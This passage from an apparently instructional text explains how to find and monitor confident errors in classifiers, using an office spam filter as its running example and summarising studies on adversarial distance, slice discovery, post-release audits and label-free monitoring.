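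The office can also reword messages without changing their meaning. "Please send the payment link again" could become "Could you resend the link so I can pay?" If the filter labels one version spam and the other genuine, at least one label must be wrong, and if both confidences are above 0.95, that error is a confident one. Staff only need to check that the two versions mean the same thing, so they can test many rewordings quickly. The method won't find errors that the filter makes on both versions.

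### Paying people to find confident errors

In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues described a game in which people tried to fool two web page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. At first, players earned a bonus of up to 50 cents for any page that a classifier got wrong. They mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easy to find. The researchers wanted harmful pages that the classifiers had missed, so they made finding those a separate task. They also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

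In the final version, the hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that players submitted. When people checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence range, they found that it had misclassified 9%. For adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that players found had a confidence of 100%, while most errors in the random sample were near the decision boundary.

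The players' errors also had something in common. A new model trained on some of them could classify others well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. But that model did little better on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample's errors did little better on the players' errors. The two methods evidently found different problems, so a tester has reason to use both. The 27% is not an estimate of the classifier's error rate, because the players chose pages they expected it to get wrong.

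Later projects used similar incentives. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge to find photographs that image classifiers mislabel. Its organisers set it up because ordinary test sets contain too few ambiguous real-world cases. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers see a simple rule that approximates how a model makes its confident predictions, and they try to find a case that breaks it. At the office, such a rule might be "messages that mention a payment link and today's date are spam".

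### Searching with an algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the first algorithm for this search. It needs only the classifier's labels and confidences, not its training data, and works in four steps:

1. Collect the predictions of one important class that have confidence above a threshold.
2. Group the ones that have similar features and similar confidence.
3. Have a person label one example from each group.
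4. Keep sampling, favouring groups that have produced many errors or that have had few checks, until the labelling budget runs out.

The researchers tested it on film and product reviews, sentences and photographs. They created blind spots deliberately, for example by training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books. The grouping step concentrated the confident errors in fewer groups than chance would.

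But the study counted any error above 0.65 confidence as a discovery. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of predictions at that level, so finding such errors may reveal nothing new. They also examined a later algorithm by Bansal and Weld that tries to find errors spread across the whole dataset. Checking the least confident predictions outscored the algorithm on its own measure of success in all four datasets.

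### The adversarial-distance study

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, therefore compared the number of errors found with the number that confidence implied:

discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over all checked predictions.

If a person checks 50 predictions at 0.9 confidence, five should be wrong. Finding ten errors would give a ratio of 2.

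The search looks for predictions that are unusually easy to overturn. For each image, a program alters the pixels slightly until the classifier's label changes, and records the average size of the alteration. It then subtracts the size typically needed for images with similar confidence to get the adversarial distance. A person labels the images with the lowest distances first, on the theory that the classifier based those predictions on fragile features.

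The researchers trained a small image classifier on each of three two-class tasks and gave each one a different weakness:

- For cats and dogs, they removed black cats from the training data.
- For men's and women's faces, they trained on colour photographs and tested on grey ones.
- For shoes and other footwear, they trained for three times as long as necessary.

The researchers corrected each classifier with temperature scaling, so that ordinary overconfidence on familiar data would not explain the results. In each search, they checked up to 50 images from a random set of 2,000 that the classifier had labelled with confidence above 0.65. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared adversarial distance with random sampling, with selecting the least confident images, and with the algorithms by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Bansal and Weld.

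Adversarial distance had the highest average discovery ratio on all three tasks. Its result for cats and dogs is the most impressive, because that classifier had little overconfidence overall and the other methods had ratios close to 1. Its ratio there was about 4 after 20 checks and more than 2 after 50. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits the lack of black cats in the training data. On the grey faces, even the other methods had ratios of nearly 2, because the classifier was overconfident in general.

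The falling ratio suggests the method is best for a short search. It also found fewer errors than checking the least confident images, though the errors it found were less expected. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, and the classifiers were small even for 2020. The method doesn't transfer directly to text, since a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. A text version might count how many words a program has to replace before the label changes, but the researchers didn't test this.

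### Searches since 2024

More recently, *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) used language models or paid workers to find confident errors, work out what other messages might cause them, and generate new training examples of that kind. Training on these examples reduced the number of high-confidence errors.

Other researchers try to describe whole groups of errors, called slices. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used a program to choose which online comments an annotator should check for membership of a group. For one group, the best version was 85.8% accurate after using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Groups with obvious shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, took a few hundred labels to learn, while some groups based on readers' reactions took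 more than 1,000. Because the groups were known in advance, the experiment tests how many labels a tester needs to map a suspected group, not whether the method finds unsuspected ones.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by concepts that people can understand. It favours small groups with a single cause over large mixed ones. For example, if a classifier often fails on blond men, CB-SLICE may separate young men from men with rosy cheeks. This makes the cause easier to fix, but leaves fewer examples in each group to confirm that cause.

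### Auditing the filter after release

Once the filter is running, staff see the messages it sends for review but not the ones it handles alone. If errors above a threshold of 0.9 doubled from 52 to 104 in every 1,000 messages, the review queue could look the same. Tenants' complaints may reveal some of the extra errors, but a tenant may not know that the office never saw their message.

The office therefore needs to audit the predictions that it acted on:

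1. Each month, draw a random sample of messages that the filter labelled without review. Sample "spam" and "genuine" labels separately, because a change in class frequencies can make one less reliable and the other more so.
2. Have staff label the messages without seeing the filter's label or confidence.
3. Count the errors and compare the number with an alarm level fixed in advance.
4. Record the share of messages above the threshold, the share with each label and the distribution of confidence, for each source of messages.
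5. If the alarm goes off, read the errors and label a fresh sample. The count that set off the alarm is likely to overstate the new error rate.
6. If the fresh sample confirms the rise, lower the share of messages handled automatically until the filter has been corrected and has passed a new threshold test.

Suppose 1% of the automatic labels were wrong at release and the office wants to notice a rise to 3%. In a sample of 300, the expected number of errors would rise from 3 to 9. The actual number varies by chance, so the alarm level has to balance false alarms against missed rises. These figures use the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events.

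| Messages audited | Expected errors at 1% | Expected errors at 3% | Alarm at | False alarms | Rises caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 errors | 2% | 35% |
| 300 | 3 | 9 | 6 errors | 8% | 88% |
| 300 | 3 | 9 | 7 errors | 3% | 79% |
| 600 | 6 | 18 | 12 errors | 2% | 95% |

With 300 messages and an alarm at seven errors, the office would miss the rise in about one month out of five. If the error rate stayed at 3%, the chance of missing it two months in a row would be 4%. The chance of a false alarm is about 3% each month, or about a third over a year, which is another reason to confirm each alarm with a fresh sample.

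An audit of this size can't replace the search for clusters. If the filter began to block the bank confirmations, which make up 0.2% of messages, the error rate would rise from 1% to 1.2%, and the alarm would go off in only about 7% of months. Staff should therefore read every error an audit finds and search for similar messages, even when the total is below the alarm level.

#### Finding the cause and refitting

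The right correction depends on what has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing first for a change in class frequencies, then for concept drift. With enough labelled examples, a tester can compare new and old messages within each class. If both spam and genuine messages look the same as before, a change in class frequencies is the likely cause, and the office can apply the correction by class odds.

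If the errors come from a new source, the office needs labelled messages from that source to fit a new temperature or threshold. If the meaning of "spam" has changed, it has to relabel its old data and retrain the filter. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest switching off the model's predictions for a small cluster with a clear description. The office could do this immediately by sending every forwarded bank confirmation to staff.

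### What monitoring without labels can detect

Tracking confidence takes little effort because it needs no labelling. In the worked example, 65% of messages had a confidence above 0.9. If nothing had changed, the share in a later batch of 1,000 would usually be between 62% and 68%. A drop to 55% would be clear evidence that the messages or the software that processes them had changed.

A change in the scores alone would not show whether the error rate above the threshold had risen. In the earlier example with two scores, the share of messages with a spam probability of 0.95 fell from half to 9.5% in the new inbox. Two different changes could produce these same scores. If the class frequencies changed and the texts within each class stayed the same, half of the messages scored 0.95 are genuine. But if the inputs changed and each text is as likely to be spam as before, only 5% of them are genuine.

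Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can always estimate accuracy from unlabelled data unless it assumes something about the kind of distribution shift.

They also propose a way to estimate the error rate on new data that often works in practice. The tester uses labelled test data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. For the filter, 16.2% of test predictions are wrong, and a threshold of 0.75 puts about 16.2% of predictions below it. If 25% of new messages fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 25%. Across a range of image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

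The estimate is of the overall error rate, and it can move in the wrong direction when errors are confident. If scammers found a wording that the filter labelled "genuine" with a confidence of 0.99, many such messages would reduce the share of messages with confidence below 0.75, so the estimated error rate would fall while the true rate rose.

Other methods have similar blind spots. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, in a setting where the bank learns which ones were fraudulent only after 30 to 180 days. A combination of signals that need no labels detected every change that affected the inputs, but it never detected a change that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Solozobov also warns that accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence are usually too high after such a change, because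 they assume the model is still calibrated.

Disagreement between models can be another signal, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses it to look for shifts that harm accuracy. But models trained on the same old labels can all agree on an answer that has since become wrong. If the office decides that builders' adverts are spam, every filter trained before the decision may confidently let them through, and only newly labelled messages will reveal the errors.
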